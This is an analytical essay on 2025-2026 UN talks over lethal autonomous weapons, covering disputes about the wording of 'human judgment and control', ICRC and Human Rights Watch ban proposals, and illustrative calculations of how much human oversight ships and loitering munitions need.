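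By the July 7, 2026 draft, the working term was "human judgement and control". Norway said this draft made clear that the term did not necessarily mean constant, direct human control. The ICRC had additional demands but called the draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty. Above all, it asked states to keep the level of detail in the measures.

### The dispute over word order

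At the session that opened on August 31, the chair proposed replacing "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment", a change that the United States and Israel welcomed. The word "human" applies to both nouns in the original phrase but only to "judgment" in the new one.

Pakistan objected that people set the area, the duration and the target profile, and that "there is no other actor who would do these things". Mentioning control without "human" might suggest that a machine could control itself. Pakistan also wanted "judgment" to come before "control", because a person judges what the law requires and then uses control to carry out that judgment. In a statement to the session, Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise recommended applying "human" to both terms.

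The United Kingdom defended the new order. It argued that armed forces comply with the law through a broad set of controls on people and equipment, of which direct human mechanisms are only one part, but that the judgment must stay human. The two positions are easier to reconcile than they sound, because even when software keeps a drone inside a boundary, a person drew that boundary. In the next sentence, the chair made this explicit by adding that human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly", and Greece accepted the reversal for that reason.

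A harder disagreement was over the rest of that sentence, which allowed direct or indirect control "provided they determine" that the attack would comply with the law. The United States and Israel thought this condition was too strict, because the law requires no such determination. Pakistan thought it was too weak, because a commander could satisfy the paragraph by predicting in good faith that an attack would be lawful, "whatever capacity it did or did not have" to restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway agreed that a decision before activation is sometimes enough, but not always.

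### Singapore's objection

Ireland proposed a different sentence, which would require people to make the necessary judgments however they exercised control, and to remain able to act on those judgments "throughout the operation of the system".

Singapore replied that the last words seemed to require constant human control, which it said would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible for any armed force to carry out. It gave the example of air defense, where a person is unlikely to have the time or mental capacity to intervene meaningfully when threats arrive within seconds. Singapore also wanted the text to refer to "anticipated" effects, because people are legally judged on what they could expect and do not have to predict effects perfectly.

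Norway answered that the Irish wording did not require constant direct control. Whenever the law requires a judgment, people must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point. For example, an officer who switches a ship's gun to automatic must be able to confine it to a sector of the sky. During the few seconds when the gun is engaging a missile, nobody can make a new judgment, so the law does not require one. If the radar then shows an airliner ten minutes away, the officer can reconsider and must be able to switch the gun off.

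This answers Singapore's example, but it shows that "throughout" was a poor word for what Norway meant. Pakistan, which supported Norway, described the remaining difference with the United States more precisely. The American delegation had also proposed that people give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control, including measures they take before using the weapon. Pakistan distinguished care, "a standard of conduct", from capacity, which is an ability to act. If the American proposal requires only care, a careful commander would satisfy it even with a weapon that nobody could restrain, but would not meet a requirement of capacity.

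### Requirements or options

The list of measures can serve as a minimum only if states must follow it. Israel proposed saying that the measures "can include, where appropriate" the items listed, and Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. But Bangladesh warned that permissive wording risked "turning essential safeguards into options", and the ICRC said the measures would become meaningless if states could treat them as optional.

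Some supporters of a minimum were prepared to leave open whether its measures were mandatory. Norway praised the chair's introductory wording as "quite clever" because it didn't specify whether they were mandatory or optional. Pakistan wanted them to be mandatory, but preferred leaving the question open to stating that they were not. This ambiguity helped the talks along, but it left unsettled whether states would have to follow the measures, which is what distinguishes a minimum from a list of good practices.

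Supporters including Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC also asked to restore the limit on the number of engagements, which the chair had dropped. Norway argued that if a weapon must stop after a certain number of strikes until someone authorizes more, its results are more likely to stay in line with what the commander intended. The chair's text still mentioned the scale of the operation, and Norway accepted that this would cover the number of strikes, though less clearly.

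### The report of September 4

On September 3, the chair circulated a revised draft and asked states to treat its paragraphs on the law, human judgment, context and measures as a package and discuss them informally that evening. According to the United Nations transcript, he had also removed a paragraph that Austria described as dealing with manufacturing and other issues. Some states rejected the paragraph's use of "shall" as treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Switzerland called the remaining text a "minimum substantive basis" for moving forward and warned against diluting it further.

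The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus the next day. The table compares it with the December 2025 draft. The comparison relies on the wording delegates used on the day of adoption, the chair's summary to the Review Conference's preparatory committee a week later, and the definition quoted in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a legal analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law.

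| Point | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Term for the human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Law with which it secures compliance | International law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Knowledge of the weapon | States should ensure that people understand its capabilities, limits and anticipated effects | People can understand its use and anticipated effects |
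| Weapons covered | Those that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator | Those capable of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life" |

The basic requirement survived. The chair described it to the committee as a requirement that specifies how people exercise control and judgment, and the relevant measures. States that had rejected any common term in 2025 joined a consensus on one in 2026.

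Most of the changes nevertheless moved the text toward the American position. On September 1, the United States had proposed the reference to law applicable in armed conflict, and the chair took it up because it matches the preamble of the CCW. Norway thought the reference would make little practical difference, since human rights law can also apply in armed conflict. Israel and the United Kingdom, like the United States, had supported the new word order.

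How firmly the report commits states to the measures is less certain. Before the report was adopted, Turkey listed paragraphs that used "must", and the paragraph containing the measures was not among them. Turkey did not present the list as complete, but the omission suggests that the measures fall short of the mandatory form Pakistan and Bangladesh had wanted.

The report's definition is close to the Pentagon's own categories. It excludes a weapon when people have chosen the specific target or a "specific group of targets". According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said in a statement for the record that a particular formation identified by the people planning the attack counts as such a group, but a class of targets from which the weapon itself selects does not. The directive has drawn much the same line since 2012, and the 2023 reissue made it explicit. EJIL: Talk! raised the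 problem that the definition depends on what a combination of components can do, so it may include loose networks in which different sensors and computers find the target each time. A commander who must set limits on "the weapon" would then need to know which parts of the network belong to it.

Turkey joined the consensus on stated conditions. It stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It understood the measure on mission parameters to permit autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person had already authorized. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, also said that every "must" reflected existing obligations and applied to each state only as far as that state was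 already bound.

One state's statement does not settle the report's meaning for the others. But Turkey and the ICRC agree more than they appear to on the main point, since both deny that control over effects is a new rule or standard. Nobody who supported the Irish or Norwegian wording in the September 1 debate asked for constant direct control. Turkey and the ICRC disagree about what the existing rules require. The ICRC holds that they already oblige every user of an autonomous weapon to limit its targets, area and duration, while Turkey holds that they oblige each state to do whatever its own treaties and customary law require, which may be less.

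Supporters of a minimum took the report as a partial success. Austria told the preparatory committee that the report fell well below expectations and that a few delegations had brought far-reaching changes at the last minute, but it still considered the text a solid basis for negotiation. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) welcomed the statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Russia also welcomed the report and, at the same meeting as Austria, repeated that each state should choose its own forms and methods of control.

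### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group left the next step to the CCW's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on November 16. By early September, 76 states had declared support for negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch, and 70 of them were among the CCW's 128 parties. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within one year.

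The CCW decides by consensus, so a majority was not enough. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that in the early hours of November 21, after the talks ran into overtime, the parties agreed to begin "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and the conference had settled on "elaborate" instead. The Guardian attributed the failure to agree on a treaty mandate to Russian objections, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) named both the United States and Russia.

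The new process runs until late 2028. Thoni expected it to work out which weapons the law forbids and which it permits subject to regulation. The mandate leaves open whether the result will be legally binding, because an "instrument" can be a treaty, such as a new protocol to the CCW, or a political declaration. Either would again need consensus. Under a declaration, a state that ignored the minimum would break a political promise, but it would break the law only where existing rules already forbid what it did.

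## The case for fixed prohibitions

A shared minimum of control would let commanders use almost any autonomous weapon if they set suitable limits on it. Supporters of fixed prohibitions think some of these weapons are unacceptable whatever limits a commander sets. They want states to ban those weapons by treaty, so that nobody has to weigh the circumstances in the field.

The ICRC, which has drafted treaty wording, wants to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. In August 2026, according to Al-Monitor (2026), one of its officials said that bans were essential for only two categories: weapons that target people and weapons with unpredictable effects. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch co-founded, also called for a ban on weapons that target people.

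### What the proposals say

The ICRC's August 2026 working paper would forbid states to develop or use autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ban would also cover any autonomous weapon whose target profile represents people. A target profile is the pattern, such as a shape, heat signature or speed, that sets off a strike when the weapon's sensors detect it. The ban would cover a drone that searches a wood for human body heat, but not one whose target profile represents tanks, even though a strike on a tank would probably kill the crew.

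The working paper would also restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. Legally, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite advantage at the time. A commander who launches a weapon at noon can be fairly sure that any enemy tank it finds at two o'clock will meet both conditions, but not that a city bus will. A bus meets them only while the enemy is using it, and it may look the same to the weapon's sensors either way.

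The problem is worse when civilian objects look like military targets. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a weapon that targets utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

The ban on unpredictable weapons in that position paper covers weapons whose design prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects. It also covers any use in which the particular user cannot do so, so a weapon with predictable effects in a desert might be banned in a town. The ICRC's main examples are weapons that keep learning after activation and swarms whose members interact in unforeseen ways. It calls using such weapons "tantamount to blind firing".

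The prohibition in the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS is narrower than the ICRC's. It bans using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL", but doesn't require anyone to be able to explain them. A weapon that recognizes targets with a neural network might therefore pass the draft's test and fail the ICRC's, because engineers can measure how often the network makes mistakes without being able to explain why it picked one object over another.

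### Recognizing surrender and injury

The legal argument for banning weapons that target people concerns soldiers as well as civilians. The law protects anyone who is surrendering, or who is defenseless because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness, so a soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds.

The ICRC doubts that any target profile could capture these changes. Armies have no single agreed sign of surrender. Canada and the United States, for example, treat a white flag as a request to talk, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender. To a sensor, a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may look much like one who is lifting the rifle to fire. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently or crawl toward the enemy for help. Whether a civilian is a lawful target can depend on motive. A civilian who steals weapons from an army base to help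 the enemy may lawfully be attacked during the theft, but one who only wants to sell them may not.

The ICRC concludes that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It adds that using large numbers of weapons that cannot recognize surrender or injury might also violate the rule against denying quarter (fighting so as to leave no survivors).

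Opponents of a ban reply that the technology may improve compliance. In September 2026 Russia said it already saw big advantages in autonomous weapons from the standpoint of humanitarian law, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Its delegate gave no evidence. A stronger version of the argument is that frightened soldiers misread surrender too, and designers could make a machine hold fire in doubtful cases where a soldier would shoot, because the machine has no life of its own to protect. If machines came to make fewer of these mistakes than soldiers do, a ban would lead to the deaths of some people it was supposed to protect.

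The ICRC's legal argument depends on what sensors and software can recognize, which can change. That possibility is a stronger objection to a permanent ban than to a ban now. A treaty could require states to review the ban after a fixed number of years, but the ICRC's wording applies "in all circumstances" and includes no review.

More reliable recognition software would lower the risk the user has to estimate, but the user would still have to judge every possible strike in advance, without knowing who will set the weapon off.

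### Killing by sensor profile

Human Rights Watch also objects that autonomous weapons that target people cause "the loss of human dignity". On this view, such a weapon kills someone because a pattern of heat, shape or movement matched a profile, without anyone considering that person as an individual or being able to show mercy. The wrong remains even if every victim is a lawful target, so better sensors cannot remove it.

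If dignity requires someone to think about each person before killing them, much of lawful warfare already violates it. Gunners shell a trench without knowing who is in it, and a bomb dropped on a headquarters kills the cook along with the general. The proposed ban would also apply the principle inconsistently, since it would still allow an autonomous weapon to kill a tank crew by matching the profile of their tank.

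Supporters of a ban can answer that gunners choose a place and time to attack, whereas an autonomous weapon sorts people into those it will kill and those it will not. This difference is real, but it does not clearly favor a ban, because a weapon that sorts people might spare a farmer standing near a soldier when a shell would kill both. Casualty data cannot settle the moral question of whether sorting people by machine is wrong in itself. Governments that think it is wrong have a reason to ban these weapons however accurate they become, while others will first want to see how the weapons perform.

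Human Rights Watch's related concern about algorithmic bias is easier to test. Software trained to recognize fighters on images of one population may make more mistakes with another. The December draft contained a request for states to prevent and mitigate unintended bias "as much as possible", including in data sets. Testing can reveal some of these errors before anyone uses the weapon, so bias alone is a better argument for strict testing than for a ban.

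### Weapons that spread to other settings

At the expert group's online meeting in May 2025, Human Rights Watch cited the history of cluster munitions in reply to some defenders of autonomous weapons, who argue that armed forces could use them safely away from civilians. Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over an area. Proponents often said they would be safe to use against tanks in a desert, but once states had these weapons, they repeatedly used them in cities and towns. The organization's speaker had seen the effects in populated areas in every conflict zone where they had documented the use of cluster munitions.

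The ICRC makes a similar argument about weapons that target people. Police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups, criminals and terrorists might also acquire them. A rule that allows a weapon only in certain settings leaves stockpiles in place, and a later government or a thief may use them anywhere.

One reply is that the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks on towns, and those who ignore this rule may also ignore a ban. A ban also binds only the states that accept it. The ICRC itself acknowledges that anti-personnel mines have not disappeared, partly because military powers are reluctant to give them up before potential adversaries do. Almost every weapon spreads, including rifles and ordinary drones, so the argument needs a further reason to think that a particular weapon is unusually dangerous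 once it spreads. Weapons that hunt people may be, because a small group could use them to attack a large number of people without finding many others willing to shoot.

The ICRC thinks bans work best when states agree on them before anyone has fielded the weapon, as they did with blinding lasers. Armies find it harder to give up a weapon once they rely on it. The ICRC's position paper describes autonomous weapons as currently being used against objects, not people, which suggests there is still time for an early ban. Stop Killer Robots also thinks states still have time to act, but it reports that armed forces are now using autonomous weapons in Ukraine and elsewhere.

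### Control first, then context

The chair asked which contextual factors should determine the level of human judgment and control. Human Rights Watch argued that the level of control should determine whether a context is appropriate, "not the other way around".

Suppose a navy has a weapon that nobody can contact after launch. If the navy considers context first, it might reason that because the enemy is jamming all communications, no contact after launch is the appropriate level of control. If it considers control first, it asks where a weapon that nobody can stop is acceptable. An empty stretch of sea might qualify, but a busy harbor would not, even under heavy jamming. Military need cannot lower the requirement, so in the harbor the navy has to use another weapon or not attack.

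This order of reasoning works well for attacks that commanders can postpone or carry out another way. It works less well for defense, because the enemy chooses when and where to fire at a ship. The crew cannot avoid an attack just because it leaves too little time for human control. Human Rights Watch accepts that "absolute human control is not required", which leaves room for such defenses, but it also wants people to exercise control at the time of the attack rather than long before it. To apply its principle, states would still have to agree on how much control a harbor or a missile attack requires.

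Human Rights Watch also wants the treaty to ban weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control. It pointed out that the Geneva draft required control but did not say that weapons without it were prohibited.

### Defensive weapons already in service

Critics of bans worry about losing defenses that armed forces already have. The ICRC designed its proposals to avoid most of this problem. It notes that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually away from civilians, and that a human operator supervises almost all of these weapons. Neither the ban on targeting people nor the "by nature" restriction would affect guns that shoot down missiles, because missiles are military by nature.

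The restriction could cause problems with newer threats. An enemy might scout a base with a consumer drone or steer a fishing boat full of explosives at a warship. Both are civilian products that have become military objectives through their use. Lawyers could argue that the explosives make the boat a weapon by nature, but the drone is harder to classify, and a base commander would want to know its status before switching on an automatic gun.

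The ICRC also proposes confining autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present, a restriction that would have a larger effect. Missile defenses that protect a city operate above civilians by design, so a literal reading would forbid their automatic modes where people most need them. The ICRC says most, but not all, autonomous weapons already operate away from civilians or with measures to keep them out. States could keep these defensive modes legal with an exception for supervised weapons that fire only at incoming munitions, much as the directive exempts some defensive weapons from special senior approval.

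### Existing law, new law and the 2026 text

The most common objection to the ban on unpredictable weapons is that it is unnecessary, because the law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons and attacks. This is largely correct for the Geneva wording, since the words "as required by IHL" tie the ban to existing duties. Human Rights Watch itself said the draft's first five paragraphs on prohibitions and use "largely reiterate" existing law, and asked for more specific bans for that reason.

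The ICRC replies that states disagree about what existing law requires of autonomous weapons, so a specific rule would give developers and commanders more certainty. But restating the law may not settle whom it binds. When Turkey joined the consensus in September, it said that accepting paragraphs worded with "must" did not mean it acknowledged that they reflect settled customary law, according to the United Nations transcript.

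The other two ICRC proposals would change the law. Current law lets armed forces use an autonomous weapon against enemy soldiers, or against a building the enemy is using, if they can comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions. The proposals would forbid both uses even when armed forces could comply. The ICRC describes the proposals as grounded in existing law, because the risk of violations is so high, but it also calls them "additional and complementary" to that law.

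The table shows what happened to each proposal. The entries for September 2026 rely on the ICRC's account of the July draft and on statements by delegates and the chair around the adoption of the report.

| Proposal | Relation to existing law | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering | Restates it | Included | Probably included |
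| No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Mostly restates it | Included | Probably included |
| No manufacture, stockpiling or transfer of weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Goes further for many states | Included | Apparently removed |
| Only military objectives by nature | Adds to it | Included as a measure, worded "military objects" | Apparently absent |
| No weapons that target people | Adds to it | Absent | Apparently absent |

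The ban on unpredictable effects was paragraph 32 of the July draft. On September 4, Turkey listed paragraph 32 among those containing "must", so some version of the ban very likely survived. The "by nature" restriction was already gone by July, and the chair's summary of the final report mentions neither it nor a ban on targeting people. The manufacturing paragraph that the chair dropped in the last week seems to have been the one on stockpiles and transfers. If so, the group removed the provision that dealt most directly with the spread of these weapons.

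In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, the campaign group Article 36 called a ban on targeting people with autonomous weapons critical for protecting civilians, but thought the lack of one was "unlikely to be resolved in the near term".

The Review Conference in November made new bans less certain. At about 2 a.m. on its last night, the draft text still proposed an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia reportedly objected to those words, and they were gone by 3:30. States can still propose bans during the next two years of talks, but the mandate no longer commits the talks to producing any.

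## Does variety rule out a common definition?

The American argument starts from the premise that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation, which almost nobody in Geneva disputes. It does not follow that a common definition is impossible. The right dose of a medicine varies with the patient, but doctors can calculate it with one formula, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and observe a common maximum. Whether states could treat human judgment similarly depends on what changes from case to case and what stays the same.

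### Four questions inside one phrase

Human involvement in an attack depends on at least four things: who exercises judgment, what they judge, how long before the strike they do so, and what information they have. The word "levels" suggests only a single scale, from less judgment to more.

Several people usually share the decision. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, distinguishes the commander who sets the rules of engagement, the commander who orders a particular attack and the person who carries out the order. The Geneva draft let "a human" authorize a substantial change to a weapon's mission, and in September 2026 Belgium warned that this person might work for the manufacturer, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

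People can also control different aspects of an attack. Crootof lists five that someone might control: why a person or object is a target, how the attacker uses force, whom or what the force harms, when the attack happens, and where. A commander who sends a weapon to search a valley for tanks decides why and roughly where to attack, but leaves software to choose the tank and when to strike.

The time between judgment and strike can run from years to seconds. Varella reported that France counts a weapon's development and programming among the stages at which people exercise judgment. At the shorter end, Finland observed that every weapon has a point of no return, after which no person can abort the attack, but added that software aboard an autonomous weapon might still be able to.

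Proposals also differ on how much the person must know. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a campaign group of scholars, wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area". Horowitz and Scharre, in a 2015 paper, called only for enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful. A commander with a day-old satellite picture would fail ICRAC's test but might pass theirs.

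These four questions make it impossible to rank every attack on one scale. Suppose a commander studies a bridge, its traffic and the nearby houses for two days, then launches a missile that nobody can call back. In another attack, an operator watches live video for fifteen seconds, then approves a strike on a truck that software has picked out. The commander had more time and knew more about the target, but the operator saw the scene just before the strike. To decide which attack involved the higher level of judgment, someone would first have to decide how much weight to give a current view of the scene compared with two days of study. Neither the directive nor the Geneva drafts contain a rule for this.

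Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order. One attack ranks above another if it is at least as good on all four questions and better on at least one. If each is better on something, neither ranks above the other. But some attacks still rank below both examples on every question. If an untrained clerk orders an attack a month ahead, without a map or a particular target in mind, people can reject it without deciding how much weight each question deserves.

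### Three cases and their arithmetic

The numbers in these cases are round and illustrative, and do not describe any particular weapon.

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 25 kilometers away, flying straight at the ship at a constant 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound. It will arrive in 25,000 ÷ 300, or about 83 seconds. If the ship's gun can hit the missile only within the last 2 kilometers, it has less than 7 seconds to do so, and the crew have about 77 seconds before it must open fire. An alert officer could check one radar track in that time and hold fire if it looked wrong. If four missiles arrived together, the officer would have an average of about 19 seconds for each. A single missile flying three times as fast would leave about 26 seconds.

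The officer makes the main decision earlier, when choosing whether to switch the gun to automatic, in which direction and for how long. That decision depends on what else is in the sky. An airliner flying at 250 meters per second covers 150 kilometers in ten minutes, so before leaving the gun on automatic for that long, the officer needs to know about aircraft up to 150 kilometers away, or keep watching and be ready to switch it off.

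Suppose a navy sends a loitering munition to find an enemy warship's air-defense radar. It searches for 30 minutes at 50 meters per second, so it can fly 90 kilometers. Without a boundary, it could strike anywhere within 90 kilometers of where it began searching, an area of about 25,400 square kilometers, roughly the size of Sicily. A commander who confines it to a square 20 kilometers on each side reduces that area to 400 square kilometers.

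A merchant ship at 15 knots travels about 14 kilometers during a half-hour search, so the commander also needs to know about ships up to 14 kilometers outside the square. Patrol aircraft could supply that information where there is little shipping. If the munition can also distinguish an air-defense radar from a merchant ship's navigation radar, the commander can reasonably make the whole judgment before launch.

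**A loitering munition in a city.** Suppose an army uses a munition with the same speed and endurance to look for truck-mounted rocket launchers in a city 10 kilometers across. The munition can cross the city in 200 seconds. A person walking at 1.4 meters per second covers about 2.5 kilometers in half an hour. If 10,000 people live in each square kilometer, about 200,000 people live close enough to any given spot to walk there in a straight line before the search ends.

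If the warhead is dangerous within 50 meters, a pedestrian can walk from the edge of that zone to its center in about 36 seconds, so information about who is near the launcher is reliable for only about half a minute. The commander does not have to predict every pedestrian's path, and a curfew or an evacuation would greatly reduce the danger. But on an ordinary afternoon, someone would need to look at the street shortly before the strike and be able to call it off.

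A careful navy or army might answer the four questions like this:

| Question | Ship's gun | Munition at sea | Munition in a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose judgment? | The officer on watch | The commander who plans the search | The commander and an operator with live video |
| About what? | Automatic mode, direction and duration | Area, duration and type of radar | Each launcher and the people near it |
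| How long before the strike? | Seconds to hours | Half an hour or more | About half a minute |
| On what information? | Radar tracks and air traffic | Shipping in and around the search area | A current view of the street |

These cases support the American premise, because the arrangement used at sea would be reckless in the city, while the city arrangement could leave the ship undefended. Ireland made a similar comparison in May 2025, saying that systems on the open sea might need less direct control than those in populated areas.

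Yet the same calculation works in all three cases. The person needs to know about everyone who could reach the danger zone between the last human look and the strike. They could be as far away as their speed multiplied by that time, a distance that ranges from 150 kilometers of sky to a few dozen meters of street.

### Saxon's reading and the effect of speed

Saxon (2016) argues in *A human touch* that faster autonomous technology, and the pressure to gain a military advantage from it, will eventually make the standard of appropriate judgment "ineffective and irrelevant". This could happen with the ship's gun. If "appropriate" means whatever the tactical situation allows, a missile three times as fast cuts the appropriate time for judgment by two thirds, and the phrase sets no minimum.

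But speed directly reduces only the time people have for judgments during the fight. An officer with 26 seconds to consider a missile may have had as much time as ever that morning to decide where the gun could fire. Saxon's prediction is therefore less convincing for decisions made in advance, provided commanders still have time to plan.

Saxon also thinks the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is becoming harder to draw. His example is an American long-range anti-ship missile, which the United States classes as semi-autonomous even though it can fly hundreds of miles and then identify and destroy a target without human oversight. At 300 meters per second, a flight of 300 miles takes about 27 minutes, almost as long as the munition's search at sea. The missile's operator has selected a target and the munition's commander only a type of target, but either decision may be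 nearly half an hour old at impact. The directive's two classes are based on what a person decided, and give little indication of when they decided it or what information they had.

### Four explanations for the missing definition

The variety of circumstances is only one possible reason nobody has settled on a definition. The concept also has several dimensions and a vague boundary, and states may gain from ambiguity.

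States on both sides of the dispute agree that circumstances matter. Denmark, which accepted the original "human judgement and control" wording, said in September 2026 that the appropriate level depends heavily on context, and the United Arab Emirates warned against a single model for all situations. This explains why states have not set a number of seconds or square kilometers. But the meaning of judgment can stay the same while the right amount changes, so the need for flexibility does not explain why the directive leaves "human judgment" undefined.

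States also agreed in September on a definition of the weapons themselves, even though the weapons differ greatly in size, speed and purpose. The comparison is imperfect, because it is usually easier to say what belongs in a category than how much of something is enough.

Delegates' explanations in May 2025 suggest that the concept has several dimensions. South Africa said control concerned engaging a target, while judgment concerned the higher-level decision to authorize the weapon's use. Mexico thought people make part of the judgment in the abstract, when they assess whether a weapon could ever be lawful. Germany said control already includes an element of judgment. These delegations could disagree even about a single weapon in a single place, so differences between cases cannot fully explain the variety. One remedy is a separate provision for each dimension. The Asia Pacific Institute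 for Law and Security, speaking also for Utrecht University, proposed one paragraph on judgment and another on control, and wanted the first to name "those who plan or decide upon an attack".

Crootof describes the vague boundary most clearly. A trained, informed person who monitors and approves everything a weapon does clearly exercises meaningful control, while someone who only presses a button on cue clearly does not. Many cases between these two are unclear. Even if a minute of study counts as judgment and a one-second glance does not, there is no exact point between them at which judgment begins.

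Vague terms can still be useful in law. Crootof's example is the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Campaigners argued that it already covered anti-personnel mines, while the United States replied that mines which deactivate or destroy themselves are not unlawful as such. Despite this dispute, the ban still settles the clear cases. Adding detail doesn't entirely remove the vagueness, because states that stop arguing about "meaningful" may start arguing about "sufficient information" or "proper training". But the fact that a definition would leave hard cases open is a weak reason not to have one.

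Finally, states can gain from ambiguity because it helps them reach agreement and leaves them free to act. Crootof points out that governments often accept a broad principle, such as the right to life, and argue about its meaning later. Ukraine told the expert group that leaving a term undefined "can be a deliberate strategy", but warned that some actors could exploit it. Sri Lanka feared that armed forces would invoke the operational context to lower the threshold of control. Ambiguity also helped states agree on the Review Conference's November mandate, which left the new instrument's legal status open.

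There is less evidence that the Pentagon chose the phrase for its ambiguity. It leaves the Pentagon more freedom than a detailed test would, but that does not prove motive. American delegates have also complained about ambiguity in rival terms and offered detailed wording of their own.

### What can stay the same when the level varies

The American premise is that the required level of human judgment changes from case to case. That rules out a uniform level, but there can still be a minimum that applies in every case. Since no single scale exists for human judgment, states would have to set a separate minimum for each of the four questions.

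The Geneva drafts set a minimum of this kind by limiting targets, area and duration, and both the officer with the gun and the commander at sea could comply with those limits.

States could instead require everyone to consider the same factors. Ireland's May 2025 list included the presence of civilians, the difficulty of distinguishing the target, and the weapon's predictability and reliability. These factors would call for little human involvement on an empty sea and close supervision in a city. But a commander can consider every factor on such a list and still make a bad decision.

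Tiers would limit that discretion. The Lieber Institute commentary recommends tiered control requirements for high-risk functions but does not specify them. One tier might cover guns that fire only at incoming munitions, and another attacks on military equipment far from civilians. The strictest could cover strikes in populated areas and require a live view and a way to call off the strike. States would agree on what each tier required, though they would still argue about borderline cases, such as a warship crossing a ferry route.

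A required procedure would leave the most room for variation. States could agree that a named person must estimate the effects before launch, record the limits and check them again if the mission changes. The commentary also suggests minimum review protocols. Senior Pentagon officials already follow a common procedure, asking the same questions about each weapon that needs their approval, even though the weapons are very different.

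The United States itself accepts that some requirements do not vary. On the afternoon of September 1, 2026, its delegation said it saw three measures as "always necessary" under the law on attacks: using the weapon within a responsible chain of command and control, assessing its anticipated effects, and limiting civilian harm. What is feasible affects the quality and degree of these measures, but not whether people must take them. The delegation also thought one part of the chair's draft was too weak because it required only that people be able to limit a weapon's effects, not that they actually limit them as the law requires.

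The delegation also objected to requiring that people be able to deactivate weapons "in a timely manner", because the law sets no time limits in the abstract. It proposed that people take feasible measures to neutralize or deactivate a weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose, an idea it took from the CCW's protocol on mines. That might mean minutes for one weapon and days for another, so the proposal sets a common test whose result varies with the case. American officials therefore can and do reject a uniform level of human judgment without rejecting every common requirement.

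Scharre and Horowitz, who are both closely connected with the directive, had gone further in their 2015 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They identified three "essential components" of meaningful human control: informed, conscious decisions; sufficient information; and a combination of design, testing and training that ensures effective control. Their list did not propose a treaty rule, but it described the concept without fixing one level of control for all weapons.

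### The law of targeting as a floor

Crootof wants the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions to serve as an "interpretative floor" for meaningful human control. States could add the concept to their legal reviews of new weapons and develop its meaning through practice, as long as their interpretation did not conflict with those duties.

This floor also limits how much control states may demand. Besides full awareness of the target area, ICRAC wanted humans to participate actively in each attack and be able to stop it quickly. Crootof objects that applying these conditions to every attack would outlaw many existing weapons, since nobody can call back an ordinary projectile. It could also endanger troops who rely on defenses that react before anyone notices the threat.

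More human control does not always reduce harm. A crewed bomber may involve more human control than a precision-guided munition, yet put its crew and nearby civilians at greater risk. Crootof concludes that states must reject any definition that prioritizes human control even where this puts soldiers and civilians in more danger.

The argument shows that variety is compatible with common legal requirements, because the same three duties apply to every attack but lead to different results in each. It is less helpful for choosing a new minimum, because the United States already accepts these duties and a floor made up only of them adds nothing to its position. Protecting soldiers can also conflict with protecting civilians. Moving a drone crew closer to a city to keep a reliable video link may protect pedestrians but expose the crew to fire. Crootof's floor does not determine how much of that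 risk the crew must accept, beyond the existing duty to take feasible precautions.

### A minimum loose enough for missile defense

A defender of the American view can accept all of this and still doubt that a minimum would achieve much. A minimum that applied to every weapon would have to let the ship's gun work, so it could not require a person to approve each target, study it for more than a few seconds or see anything beyond a radar track.

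If an army applied the same minimum in the city, a commander could set the munition's area and duration in the morning, release it in the afternoon and have nobody watch the street. The attack might well be unlawful, but only because it violated existing duties. In the notation above, *m* cannot exceed the level required in the least demanding case, and the city may require far more.

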